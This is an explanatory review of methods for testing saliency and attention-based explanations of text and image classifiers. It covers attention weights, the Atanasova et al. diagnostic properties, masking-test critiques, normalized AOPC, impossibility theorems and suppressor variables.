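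For that goal and that user, the argument is hard to refute. But it does not settle which saliency method to use. Bastings and Filippova endorse none in particular and note that some are unreliable. They also accept that attention may be useful for other purposes. In one study they cite, people completed a task faster with attention maps from a network trained on human annotations than with random or ordinary attention maps.

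Bibal and colleagues reply that networks learn attention weights anyway, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations. They add that the debate has prompted attempts to make the weights better explanations. Brunner and colleagues (2020), for example, separate the part of the attention weights that affects the output from the part that does not. In the example of two words with the same hidden state, only the sum of their weights affects the output, not how it is divided between them. More generally, adding any changes δₜ to the weights leaves the output the same as long as Σₜ δₜhₜ = 0. Discarding the part that does not affect the output removes some of the ambiguity that Jain and Wallace exploited, though the hidden states still mix information from several words.

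### Attention in large language models

The LSTMs of 2019 had one attention layer that produced one weight per word. Large language models are transformers, which have dozens of layers, each with many attention "heads", and every head computes a separate set of weights for each word in the text. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and 40 heads per layer produces about 160,000 sets of attention weights for a text of 100 words. A single map has to select from these sets or average them, and *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) points out that the average over several heads can look quite different from the weights from any one head.

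That paper proposes to solve the problem during training, with a penalty that steers attention towards designated blocks of the text. It argues that there is then no gap between the explanation and the mechanism, because the resulting attention patterns contribute directly to the prediction. But the LSTMs' attention weights also contributed directly to the prediction, and Jain and Wallace could still shuffle them with little effect on the prediction.

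*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends the experiments to four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2. The paper first confirms that an intervention has moved attention from some words to others (here, 16% to 24% of the total), and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first step, an unchanged output could mean that the intervention had failed to move the attention. Testing for a change in a predicted direction is also stricter than testing for any change, since almost any disturbance might alter a language model's next word.

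By the time of their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe no longer considered attention very useful for explaining single predictions of such models. They still thought it important for studying how transformers work in general, such as how certain heads copy words from earlier in a text. They also agreed that no single answer fits every case, even for LSTMs, and that without a known correct explanation for comparison, researchers have to persuade readers that they are testing for the right properties. By then they had also worked together on a classifier meant to be faithful by design, which first thresholds attention weights to obtain an explanation and only then makes its prediction.

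## Measuring five properties of word-level explanations

A developer who takes Bastings and Filippova's advice still has to choose a saliency method. To guide that choice, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) defined five properties that a program can compute for any saliency method in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They did not ask people to rate explanations because they thought raters often disagree and mostly reward what looks reasonable. They measured the five properties for the gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME.

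The three gradient-based methods score every number in a word's embedding, but a reader wants one score per word. Atanasova and colleagues combined the scores in two ways, by taking their average and by taking their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a word's embedding has scores of 3, −4 and 0, the average is −0.33 and the L2 norm is 5. Positive and negative scores can cancel in the average, while the L2 norm is never negative and so produces an absolute map. Counting both versions of each gradient-based method, the comparison covers nine methods.

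The study used three datasets in which people had marked the words that justify the label. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. The sentence pairs average 27 words, with about 5 marked. The movie reviews average 835 words, with 56 marked, and the tweets, labelled by sentiment, average about 20 words, with 10 marked.

For each collection, the team trained a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and BERT with five random seeds each, and kept five untrained copies of each network. BERT was the best classifier on all three collections, with F1 scores between 0.78 and 0.89. The LSTM scored only 0.57 on the movie reviews, where always giving the same answer would score about 0.33. The team included maps of random scores as a baseline.

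### Agreement with human rationales

The first property is how highly a map ranks the words that people marked. Average precision measures this. For each marked word, it takes the share of marked words among those ranked at or above it, then averages these shares.

Suppose an annotator has marked "dull" and "tedious" in "a dull and tedious film", and a map ranks "dull" first, "film" second and "tedious" third. The share is 1/1 at "dull" and 2/3 at "tedious", so the average precision is (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83. If the two marked words came last, it would be (1/4 + 2/5)/2 = 0.33. The score for the whole collection is the mean over its N texts,

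MAP = (1/N) Σᵢ AP(wᵢ, ωᵢ)

where wᵢ records which words of text i people marked and ωᵢ is the map for the correct label. Higher is better.

A random ranking of the five-word sentence would score 0.59 on average, so scores are hard to interpret without a random baseline. The baseline depends on how many words people marked. It was 0.57 for the tweets, 0.30 for e-SNLI and 0.08 for the movie reviews. Gradient times input with the L2 norm had the highest agreement for BERT on all three datasets, at 0.77, 0.62 and 0.19.

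On e-SNLI, the gradient with the L2 norm scored 0.50 for the trained LSTM and 0.41 for the untrained one, so more than half of the method's advantage over random scores was present before the network had learned anything about contradictions.

Agreement with people is close to plausibility, and a faithful map may well disagree with them. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model that answers multiple-choice questions about a document with 65.7% accuracy. When given only the document and the options, without the question, the model still gave its original answer in 64.0% of cases. People would mark words in the question as essential, but a faithful map for this model might often give those words low scores.

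Atanasova and colleagues measure agreement with human reasoning because they assume that maps resembling it are easier to understand. Only experiments with people could confirm that assumption. They do not claim that agreement shows faithfulness, and in their results high agreement and high faithfulness did not always occur together.

### Confidence indication

When a model is sure of a label, the evidence for that label should stand out in the map. Atanasova and colleagues therefore test how well one can predict the model's confidence from its maps. With two classes, they subtract each word's score for the other class from its score for the predicted class, and add up the differences:

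SD = Σⱼ (ωⱼ,predicted − ωⱼ,other)

With more classes, they use the maximum, minimum and average of the differences. A logistic regression then predicts the confidence from SD. The score is the average size of its error, so lower is better.

Suppose "superb" in "superb film" scores 0.8 for "positive" and −0.7 for "negative", while "film" scores 0.05 and −0.05. Then SD is 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. For "watchable film", where "watchable" scores 0.2 and −0.1, SD is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the model's confidence is 0.97 for the first phrase and 0.60 for the second, and the regression predicts 0.93 and 0.66, the errors are 0.04 and 0.06, which average 0.05.

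A regression can do well on this test without using the map, because BERT is nearly always confident and always predicting the average gives a low error. On e-SNLI, random scores gave an error of only 0.087. The team corrected for this by repeating the low-confidence examples in the regression's training data until all levels of confidence were equally common. The error for random scores then rose to 0.276, compared with 0.158 for Shapley value sampling and 0.259 for the gradient with the L2 norm.

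Shapley value sampling, LIME and occlusion generally did best. Atanasova and colleagues expected this because these methods calculate their scores from changes in the model's confidence. Exact Shapley values for a class add up to the model's output for the full text minus its output with every word absent, so their total nearly determines the model's confidence. The L2 norm discards the signs that separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. For the CNN on e-SNLI, gradient times input had an error of 0.153 with averaging, which keeps the signs, and 0.225 with the L2 norm.

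A developer can read the confidence directly from the model and doesn't need a map for that. The property matters more for a reader who sees only the map and might assume that a strong-looking map means the model is confident.

### Masking the highest-ranked words

To measure faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues replace the highest-ranked 10% of the words in each text with a mask token, a placeholder that carries no meaning, and recalculate the model's F1. They repeat this in steps of 10% up to 100%. If the map gives the highest ranks to the words the model relied on, F1 should fall early. Testing several percentages avoids having to justify a single cut-off.

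They define the score as an area under a curve,

AUC-TP = area under [F1(nothing masked) − F1(i% masked)], for i from 0 to 100

By this formula a larger area is better, because it measures how far F1 has fallen. But in the table of results, lower is better, and the numbers make sense only as the area under F1 itself. The two areas add up to the F1 score with nothing masked. For example, if F1 is 0.9 with nothing masked, 0.4 with half the words masked and 0.2 with all of them masked, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.475 under F1 and 0.425 under the drop. For any one model, both versions therefore rank the methods in the same order.

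On e-SNLI with BERT, the area under F1 (in percent, lower is better) was 56.1 for random scores and between 37 and 38 for all three gradient-based methods with the L2 norm. LIME scored 48.1, while occlusion was hardly better than random at 55.2. The mean and standard deviation for Shapley value sampling are identical to those for random scores, which looks like a copying error.

By contrast, no method ranked the words of the long movie reviews measurably better than chance. With BERT, the best method had an area of 49.1 and random scores had 49.3, a negligible difference given that the best method's area varied by about 9 points between seeds. Occlusion did much worse than random scores, at 69.0.

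### Consistency across models and across texts

Rationale consistency compares several networks on the same text. If two networks process a text in similar ways, their maps should be similar, and if they process it differently, the maps should differ. Atanasova and colleagues don't infer similar processing from similar predictions, since two networks can reach the same label in different ways. They compare the networks' internal activations instead. For networks s and p, the score is the Spearman rank correlation, over all texts xᵢ, between

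D(Mₛ(xᵢ), Mₚ(xᵢ)) and D(ωₛ(xᵢ), ωₚ(xᵢ))

the distance between their activations and the distance between their maps. For example, suppose that two networks' activations differ by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on three texts. If their maps differ by 0.2, 0.25 and 0.7, the order is the same and the correlation is 1. If the maps differ by 0.25, 0.2 and 0.7, the first two change places and it is 0.5.

The networks share an architecture but have different seeds, and some are untrained, so that the comparison includes pairs that process a text very differently. The property resembles the parameter randomization test in this respect, but it measures whether a map changes by an appropriate amount, not just whether it changes.

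Dataset consistency compares pairs of texts on the same network. Texts that produce similar activations should get similar maps. To include both similar and different texts, the team chose the 2,000 pairs with the most words in common and another 2,000 at random from the rest. Higher scores are better for both kinds of consistency.

Using activations partly answers another objection from Ju and colleagues. They criticise tests that change a few words of a text without changing its meaning or the predicted label, and then fault a method if its map changes. The map may have changed because the model's reasoning did. With only two classes, a model would give the same label half the time even if its reasoning were random.

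But activations are a rough measure of reasoning, because they include everything a network has encoded about a text, whether or not it affected the label. A map that showed only the size of each word's activations might score very well on both properties and still not distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. Dataset consistency also subtracts one text's map from another's, although the third word of one text has no particular connection with the third word of another.

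Random scores should have a correlation of about zero, and they usually did. On the movie reviews, however, their correlation for rationale consistency with the CNN was 0.426, higher than for two of the real methods. Random scores cannot reflect a network's reasoning, so something else must affect both distances. Text length is a plausible cause, since it varies a great deal among the reviews.

No method scored highest on rationale consistency in every case. For BERT on e-SNLI, LIME had the highest correlation at 0.519, while for the CNN, the gradient and guided backpropagation with the L2 norm tied for the highest at 0.819. Correlations for dataset consistency were mostly lower, reaching about 0.4 for BERT on e-SNLI but no more than 0.041 for the CNN on tweets.

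### What the overall average contains

Atanasova and colleagues rescaled the results to lie between 0 and 1, then averaged them. A gradient-based method with the L2 norm had the best average in seven of the nine combinations of network and dataset. LIME came first in the other two (BERT on e-SNLI and the CNN on tweets), with a gradient-based method second. They concluded that gradient-based methods are best overall.

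These are the results for BERT on the movie reviews:

| Method | Agreement (higher is better) | Confidence error (lower) | Area under F1 (lower) | Rationale consistency (higher) | Dataset consistency (higher) | Overall average (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.079 | 0.160 | 49.3 | −0.035 | 0.127 | 0.517 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.168 | 0.120 | 65.8 | 0.234 | 0.078 | 0.481 |
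| LIME | 0.127 | 0.184 | 59.0 | 0.269 | 0.236 | 0.604 |
| Occlusion | 0.091 | 0.196 | 69.0 | 0.341 | 0.003 | 0.323 |
| Gradient, average | 0.187 | 0.197 | 49.3 | 0.423 | 0.023 | 0.671 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.188 | 0.195 | 49.1 | 0.405 | −0.043 | 0.687 |
| Gradient times input, average | 0.118 | 0.198 | 64.5 | 0.426 | 0.008 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 50.2 | 0.397 | 0.028 | 0.676 |
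| Guided backpropagation, average | 0.109 | 0.196 | 67.7 | −0.083 | 0.017 | 0.236 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | 0.189 | 0.192 | 49.5 | 0.409 | 0.019 | 0.676 |

Random scores contain no information about the model, but their overall average of 0.517 is higher than the averages for occlusion and Shapley value sampling. This is partly because they did well on the masking test and on dataset consistency, where most of the real methods failed, but those two results alone don't explain the average.

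The paper describes the average as the mean of all properties. The published numbers add up, however, only if computing time counts as a sixth property, and if the best method on each property gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For random scores, the six values are then 0 for agreement, 0.49 for confidence, 0.99 for masking, 0.09 for rationale consistency, 0.53 for dataset consistency and 1 for computing time, because random scores cost almost nothing to produce. Their mean is 0.517. (The match also requires a dataset consistency of 0.043 for the gradient with the L2 norm, so the minus sign in the table is probably a misprint.)

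If computing time were excluded, random scores would fall to 0.42 and Shapley value sampling would rise to 0.58. Occlusion would stay below random scores, at 0.19. The gradient with the L2 norm would still score highest, at 0.62.

For the CNN on tweets, leaving out computing time changes which method ranks first. The published averages, which include it, are 0.681 for LIME, 0.636 for gradient times input with the L2 norm and 0.630 for Shapley value sampling. The averages over the five properties alone are 0.76 for Shapley value sampling, 0.62 for LIME and 0.56 for gradient times input. So the claim that a gradient-based method always comes first or second depends on counting speed, which is desirable but doesn't measure the quality of an explanation.

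The new winner, Shapley value sampling, shows how little an average of such different properties can mean. It did nearly as badly as any method on the masking test there, with an area of 64.7 against 35.9 for gradient times input. Its high average comes partly from dataset consistency, where its correlation was only 0.037, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the correlations for all methods ranged only from −0.102 to 0.041, so rescaling turned 0.037 into 0.97. Rescaling also makes every score depend on which other methods are compared, so adding one very bad method would move all the others closer together.

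There is also no reason to weight the properties equally. Someone auditing a model for bias might care almost entirely about faithfulness and reject an unfaithful map even if it agreed with annotators or was quick to compute. That person would learn more from the separate columns than from the average.

### Signs and the case of guided backpropagation

Replacing the average with the L2 norm raises the overall score for guided backpropagation from 0.236 to 0.676, but for the plain gradient only from 0.671 to 0.687. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between words. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient has just as many numbers to average.

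The software is a more likely explanation. Captum, a library of saliency methods, returns the absolute value of the gradient by default, but its guided backpropagation keeps the signs. If the team used Captum or similar code, positive and negative scores would have cancelled during averaging for guided backpropagation but not for the plain gradient.

This would also mean that four of the versions are unsigned: the plain gradient with either kind of aggregation, and gradient times input and guided backpropagation with the L2 norm. These four did better on the masking test than the other five in all nine combinations of network and dataset. The other five included LIME, Shapley value sampling and occlusion, which do not use gradients and which nobody tested without their signs. The apparent advantage of gradients over these three methods may therefore be an advantage of unsigned maps over signed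 ones.

It is odd that signed maps do worse, because hiding the words that support the correct label and leaving those that count against it should lower F1 fastest. Occlusion did much worse than chance on the movie reviews, which can only happen if a ranking reliably leaves important words until last. The highest scores may sometimes have belonged to words that counted against the correct label. The team does not report which class it computed the maps for in this test.

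Guided backpropagation's good results also need not contradict its failures on images, because for BERT, Captum would return the ordinary gradient. Captum changes the backward pass only at ReLU modules, and BERT uses a smoother function called GELU instead. The e-SNLI results fit this, since the two methods with the L2 norm had the same area under F1 (38.01) and the same agreement with people (0.615). The one large difference was in dataset consistency, 0.404 for guided backpropagation and 0.027 for the gradient. This looks like another misprint, because their overall averages, 0.782 and 0.781, would otherwise be further apart.

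Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient were also nearly identical for the LSTM, whose standard units contain no ReLUs, and for the CNN, which does use them. According to Captum's documentation, its implementation of guided backpropagation misses ReLUs written as function calls instead of modules, which could explain the CNN result. A good result for "guided backpropagation" here is therefore probably a result for the plain gradient, as with the newest object detector that Padmanabhan and colleagues tested, and it does not answer the criticism of guided backpropagation on images.

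### Is a masked text a fair test?

The objection to erasing pixels also applies to masking words, since performance may fall only because the input is unlike the training data. BERT saw masked words during pretraining, but not texts made up mostly of masks.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a stronger argument. When replacing words lowers a particular trained model's confidence, the replacement is clearly the cause. In their view, the problem is that the score doesn't measure what people expect. People expect a map to reflect what the model learned from its data, but predictions on masked texts may depend instead on the random seed or on settings chosen before training.

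They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words from a dictionary as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, one mask token. The model never saw that input during this training, so nothing in the data determined its prediction for it. Suppose two such models, trained with different seeds, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2. "Superb" then gets an importance of 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

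Their remedy is to train the model on masked texts as well. For every text in a training batch, the batch also includes a copy with the original label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This made the models much more robust to masking and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Choosing a better way of removing words also helped, but less.

This is a good solution for someone who is about to train a model. It does not help with evaluating methods on an existing model, because retraining produces a different model. Using the same kind of masking for all nine methods does not make the earlier comparison fair, since some rankings may produce stranger texts than others.

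Hase and colleagues also searched directly for the set of words that gives the best masking score. When every method had the same computing budget, only their own search procedure consistently beat random search, while established methods such as LIME and integrated gradients did not. Someone who wanted only a high masking score from an explanation could largely do without saliency methods and search for the highest-scoring words directly.

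### Circular evaluation

Ju and colleagues argue that a masking test is itself a saliency method. If the test deletes a single word, its result is that word's leave-one-out score. Testing a saliency map this way measures how similar it is to leave-one-out scores, which nobody has shown to be correct.

They tested this with three methods on a BERT model that classifies sentences from film reviews. One was leave-one-out itself. Marg replaces a word with others that a language model considers likely in that position. HEDGE scores a stretch of text by replacing everything else with padding, a token that normally fills empty space. Ju and colleagues then changed the way the test altered the text (higher is better):

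| Method | Deleting important words | Replacing important words | Padding unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scored best on the test that most resembled it. Anyone introducing a new method could therefore choose a test that favours it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use masking tests to rank methods.

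That seems too strong, because the three tests measure different things and for some purposes one of them is the right test. A company that wants to know whether its classifier would still reject an application without a certain sentence should delete the sentence and rerun the classifier. The result shows how the model behaves in that case, even if it is not a general measure of faithfulness. But a researcher who reports only one test should explain why it is the relevant one, and a ranking that holds up under several tests is more convincing.

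Circularity also cannot easily explain the results of Atanasova and colleagues. Of their methods, occlusion most resembles the masking test, because it replaces one word at a time with a neutral value. Circularity should therefore have favored occlusion, but it was among the worst. Hiding one word can have little effect when another word carries the same information, so occlusion's ranking of single words may poorly predict the effect of hiding many together.

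### Comparing scores across models

Atanasova and colleagues also compared networks. On e-SNLI, seven of the nine methods had their best masking score with the CNN, which the team suggested is easier to explain because its architecture is simple. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows why such comparisons can mislead even when every map is perfect.

Their measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), removes the words of a text one by one in order of importance and averages the drop in the output over all the steps. They apply it to two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

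f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

For a linear model, the exact contribution of each input is known, so one can remove the inputs in the right order. After each step, the output of f₁ has dropped by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. For f₂, the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90. The map of f₂ scores better only because f₂ relies mainly on one input.

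The best possible score also depends on how a model combines its inputs. If a model needs only one of two words to give its answer, removing one has no effect, but if it needs both, removing either changes the answer. For two four-input models that differ only in this respect, the best possible scores were 0.6 and 0.925.

The limits also varied among language models. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the words could achieve for that model and text:

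NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Trying every ordering is impossible for all but very short texts, since even ten words have more than 3.6 million orderings. A beam search approximates the limits by building orderings one word at a time and keeping only the most promising. Even so, the search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text with BERT.

Rescaling often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful maps. On one dataset, the rank correlation between the order of the models before and after rescaling was as low as 0.25. The order of the saliency methods within a model changed much less, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared unscaled scores across models, and think those studies' conclusions may need re-examining.

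So the objection leaves Atanasova and colleagues' comparison of methods largely intact but undermines their comparison of networks. Another problem is that their measure, the area under F1, also depends on how well the network classifies unmasked texts. On the movie reviews, the best area was 35.9 for the LSTM and 49.1 for BERT, which makes the LSTM's maps look more faithful. But the LSTM's F1 was only 0.57 before masking, so it had less room to drop.

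The overall averages also can't show whether a method explains one network better than another, because the rescaling gives the best method 1 and the worst 0 within each network, however good or bad they all are. A higher average means only that a method did well compared with the others on the same network. The averages were often higher for the CNN than for BERT, and the team took this as a sign that the methods may work less well on large, complex networks, but the rescaled scores don't allow that comparison.

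### Training explanations to have the properties

Atanasova's later thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), describes using three of the properties not only as tests but also as additional training signals, so that a system learns to produce explanations with faithfulness, dataset consistency and confidence indication.

Training a system on these measures could improve its explanations if the measures are good enough, but it would also reward the system for exploiting their flaws. For instance, the system could score better on confidence indication by giving an irrelevant comma a high saliency score whenever the model is confident. A researcher would then need a different test to tell whether the explanations had become more faithful or only scored better.

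## Why passing the tests does not make an explanation useful

Even a saliency method that passes the tests honestly, without exploiting their flaws, may be of no help to a practitioner. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A sanity check tests a necessary condition, a property that any acceptable explanation should have.
2. Meeting a necessary condition is not enough. A car needs fuel to run, but a full tank does not make up for a missing engine.
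3. Whether an explanation is useful depends on a person, a question that person has about the model, and a task that the answer would help with.
4. The tests of Adebayo and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter, and Atanasova and colleagues contain no such person, question or task.

A method can therefore pass all of these tests and still be useless. This conclusion is sound, though some of the premises need qualifying.

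### What a pass is worth

The property that a randomization test checks may not be strictly necessary, even for faithfulness. Accurate maps of a trained network and a random one can look alike if the image contains only one thing to respond to. A random network can also extract some useful information from an image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a convolutional network with random weights can reach 4% accuracy on ImageNet with a single trained linear layer on top, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. It therefore argues that requiring a random network's map to contain no information is too strict, and that the map should only have to depend strongly on the network.

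An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, like the map that encoded right and wrong answers in commas and full stops. So a failed test does not prove that a method is useless, and the premise holds only under Adebayo and colleagues' restriction to tasks that depend on what the model learned.

These qualifications don't make a pass worth more. If a condition is not even necessary, meeting it proves less.

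Axioms for explanations have the same limit. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) points out that a method can satisfy several of them by giving every pixel the same score. The resulting map is plain grey, yet its scores can add up to the network's output, they change smoothly with the image, and two networks that compute the same function get the same map. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) accepts such axioms as meaningful sanity checks but adds that they do not define when an explanation is correct or fit for a purpose.

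Passing is still some evidence that a method is useful, and the evidence is stronger when the test excludes more useless methods. Suppose that 20 out of 100 methods are useful for some task and that all 20 pass. If half of the other 80 fail, the share of useful methods among those that pass rises from 20% to 33%. If only 8 of the 80 fail, it rises to 22%. A randomization test scored as pass or fail probably raises the share by little more than that, since every method that Hedström and colleagues examined responded to randomization to some degree.

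### Explanations that pass and help nobody

For each kind of test, one can invent an explanation that passes and is of no use:

| Test | Explanation that passes | Why it does not help | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter randomization | Random dots, with the network's weights as the seed | The dots have nothing to do with the image | A masking test |
| Agreement with human rationales | A copy of the annotators' marks | It is the same for every model | Parameter randomization |
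| Confidence indication | The model's confidence, written on the first word | The user could read the confidence directly | A masking test |
| Consistency across models and texts | The size of each word's activations | It does not separate evidence for a label from evidence against it | Comparing the maps for two labels |
| Uniform attention weights | Attention that the network needs overall but that misleads on one text | The highlighted word may not matter to this prediction | Deleting the word from this text |
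| Any test of faithfulness | A printout of all the network's weights | Nobody can read it | An experiment with people |

The dots would also pass the label randomization test, because the test compares two networks with different weights. Binder and colleagues showed that noise improves a map's result on the usual similarity scores, so the dots would rank near the top. But hiding the pixels under the densest dots would lower the network's output no more than hiding pixels at random.

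The attention example is the least contrived. Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform weights lowered F1 across the Diabetes dataset, so the learned weights helped with some of the notes. For many others, the network would presumably have given the same answer without them. A doctor looking at the attention map of a single note cannot tell from the F1 scores whether the learned weights mattered for that note. Even if they did, the highlighted word may not have been important, because the LSTM mixes information between words.

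Most of these explanations pass one test and fail another, which is a good reason to run several. The printout, however, would pass any test of faithfulness, since anyone with a computer could reproduce every prediction from it. A saliency map can also pass the tests and be of little use to a reader in a hurry. For example, the exact map of a linear classifier for a 400-word review would do well in a masking test and change completely when the weights do, but it would take too long to read.

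Nobody would seriously propose the dots or the copied annotations as explanations, so these examples show only that a method can pass the tests without being useful. Popular methods can do this too.

### When a map is no better than a guess

Integrated gradients is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, is also complete, but it uses the average output over many baseline inputs instead of the output for a single baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness can make a map useless for a common kind of question.

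The simplest case is a model with one input. Let x be an applicant's income, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and this applicant has 1, and let f(x) be the score for approving a loan. Because the method is complete and there is only one input, the income must receive the score f(1) − f(0). Consider three models:

- f₁(x) = x
- f₂(x) = 4x up to x = 0.4, and 2 − x from there on
- f₃(x) = x or 1 − x, whichever is larger

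The saliency map gives income a score of 1 for f₁ and f₂ and a score of 0 for f₃. The applicant wants to know whether earning a little more would help. It would under f₁, but under f₂ it would lower the approval score, although the two models have identical maps. Under f₃ it would help exactly as much as under f₁, although the map gives income no importance.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers every method that is complete and also linear, which means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. A user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves when one input moves within a certain distance of its present value, for example that it rises or that it falls. The user sees only the map and may apply any rule to it. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability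 of accepting the first hypothesis among all models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of accepting the second hypothesis among all models for which that one is true. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Ignoring the map and tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the map is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

The proof assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the model is flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and almost any way outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. Whatever the model does near the input, we can then adjust its behaviour far away until the map shows any score we choose. Linear models are not flexible enough for this, and for them the map is correct.

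The gradient avoids this problem because it does not depend on a distant baseline. At x = 1 it is 1, −1 and 1 for the three models, which is what the applicant needs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input. For larger changes, it can fail too.

The theorem is about the worst case, and trained models may be better behaved than f₂ and f₃. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained small networks on five tables of data, such as credit applications and wine measurements, and on three image collections. They used the maps to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to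 that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

The results for tables are more worrying than those for images, because each question about an image concerned a single pixel, and hardly anyone consults a saliency map about one pixel. A map might still show correctly that the network responds to the bird as a whole.

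Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then answering it directly by running the model on many altered inputs. This is reliable but can take a lot of computation. They estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to find out, with over 90% sensitivity, whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% could change the output by more than 1%, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A few runs would be enough to test the effect of a single applicant's income.

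### Inputs that matter to the model but not to the label

A map can also mislead when it is right about the model. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two measurements. The label z is 1 or −1. The first measurement is the label plus some noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. x₂ is unrelated to the label, but a model that computes x₁ − x₂ gets the label exactly right because the noise cancels. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable.

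The gradient of this model is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the two inputs look equally important. A masking test would also make x₂ look important. If the label is −1 and the noise is 2, then x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 2, and the model correctly returns −1. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output to 1, which is wrong. Wilming and colleagues show that many other methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and common versions of SHAP, also assign importance to suppressors such as x₂.

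Haufe and colleagues describe how this might happen in medicine. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses the patient's age to work out whether a reading is unusual. A saliency map that highlights age is therefore faithful to the model, but a doctor might conclude from it that older people are more likely to have the disease. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might instead distrust a correct model for using it, a mistake that *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warns about.

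Wilming and colleagues define an important input as one that is statistically associated with the label, so they conclude that methods which highlight suppressors are at fault. But this definition suits only one of the questions people have. One of the few methods that meet it multiplies the model's weights by the covariances of the inputs. In the example, this gives each input its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. These scores are useful to the doctor who wants to know what is related to the disease, but a developer who used them to decide which measurements to stop collecting would drop x₂ and spoil the model.

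A regulator checking a hiring model for discrimination needs to know whether it penalises women. If the map highlights the applicant's sex, the model may be doing that, or it may be using sex to remove a bias from some other input. Haufe and colleagues think that the map alone cannot settle such questions, because the answer depends on how the inputs and the label are related in the world, and that no single explanation can serve the regulator, the doctor and the developer. It is hard to estimate how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. According to *Scrutinizing XAI*, the frequency is likely to vary between fields and should be studied using simulations with realistic data for each application.

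These cases support the premise that an explanation's usefulness depends on a person, a question and a task. In *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) similarly consider interpretability poorly specified without a particular audience and problem. They distinguish how accurately an interpretation describes a model from how relevant it is to that audience.

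The tests contain no person, question or task, with some partial exceptions. Atanasova and colleagues used human annotations, but the annotators were justifying the labels of texts and had no task involving the model. Someone can also use a masking test to find out what the model would do without certain words, if that is their question.

### Measures that contradict each other

Measures of faithfulness often disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This suggests that the tests do not measure one underlying quality, so a practitioner has less reason to hope that a method that scores well on them will be useful for most purposes.

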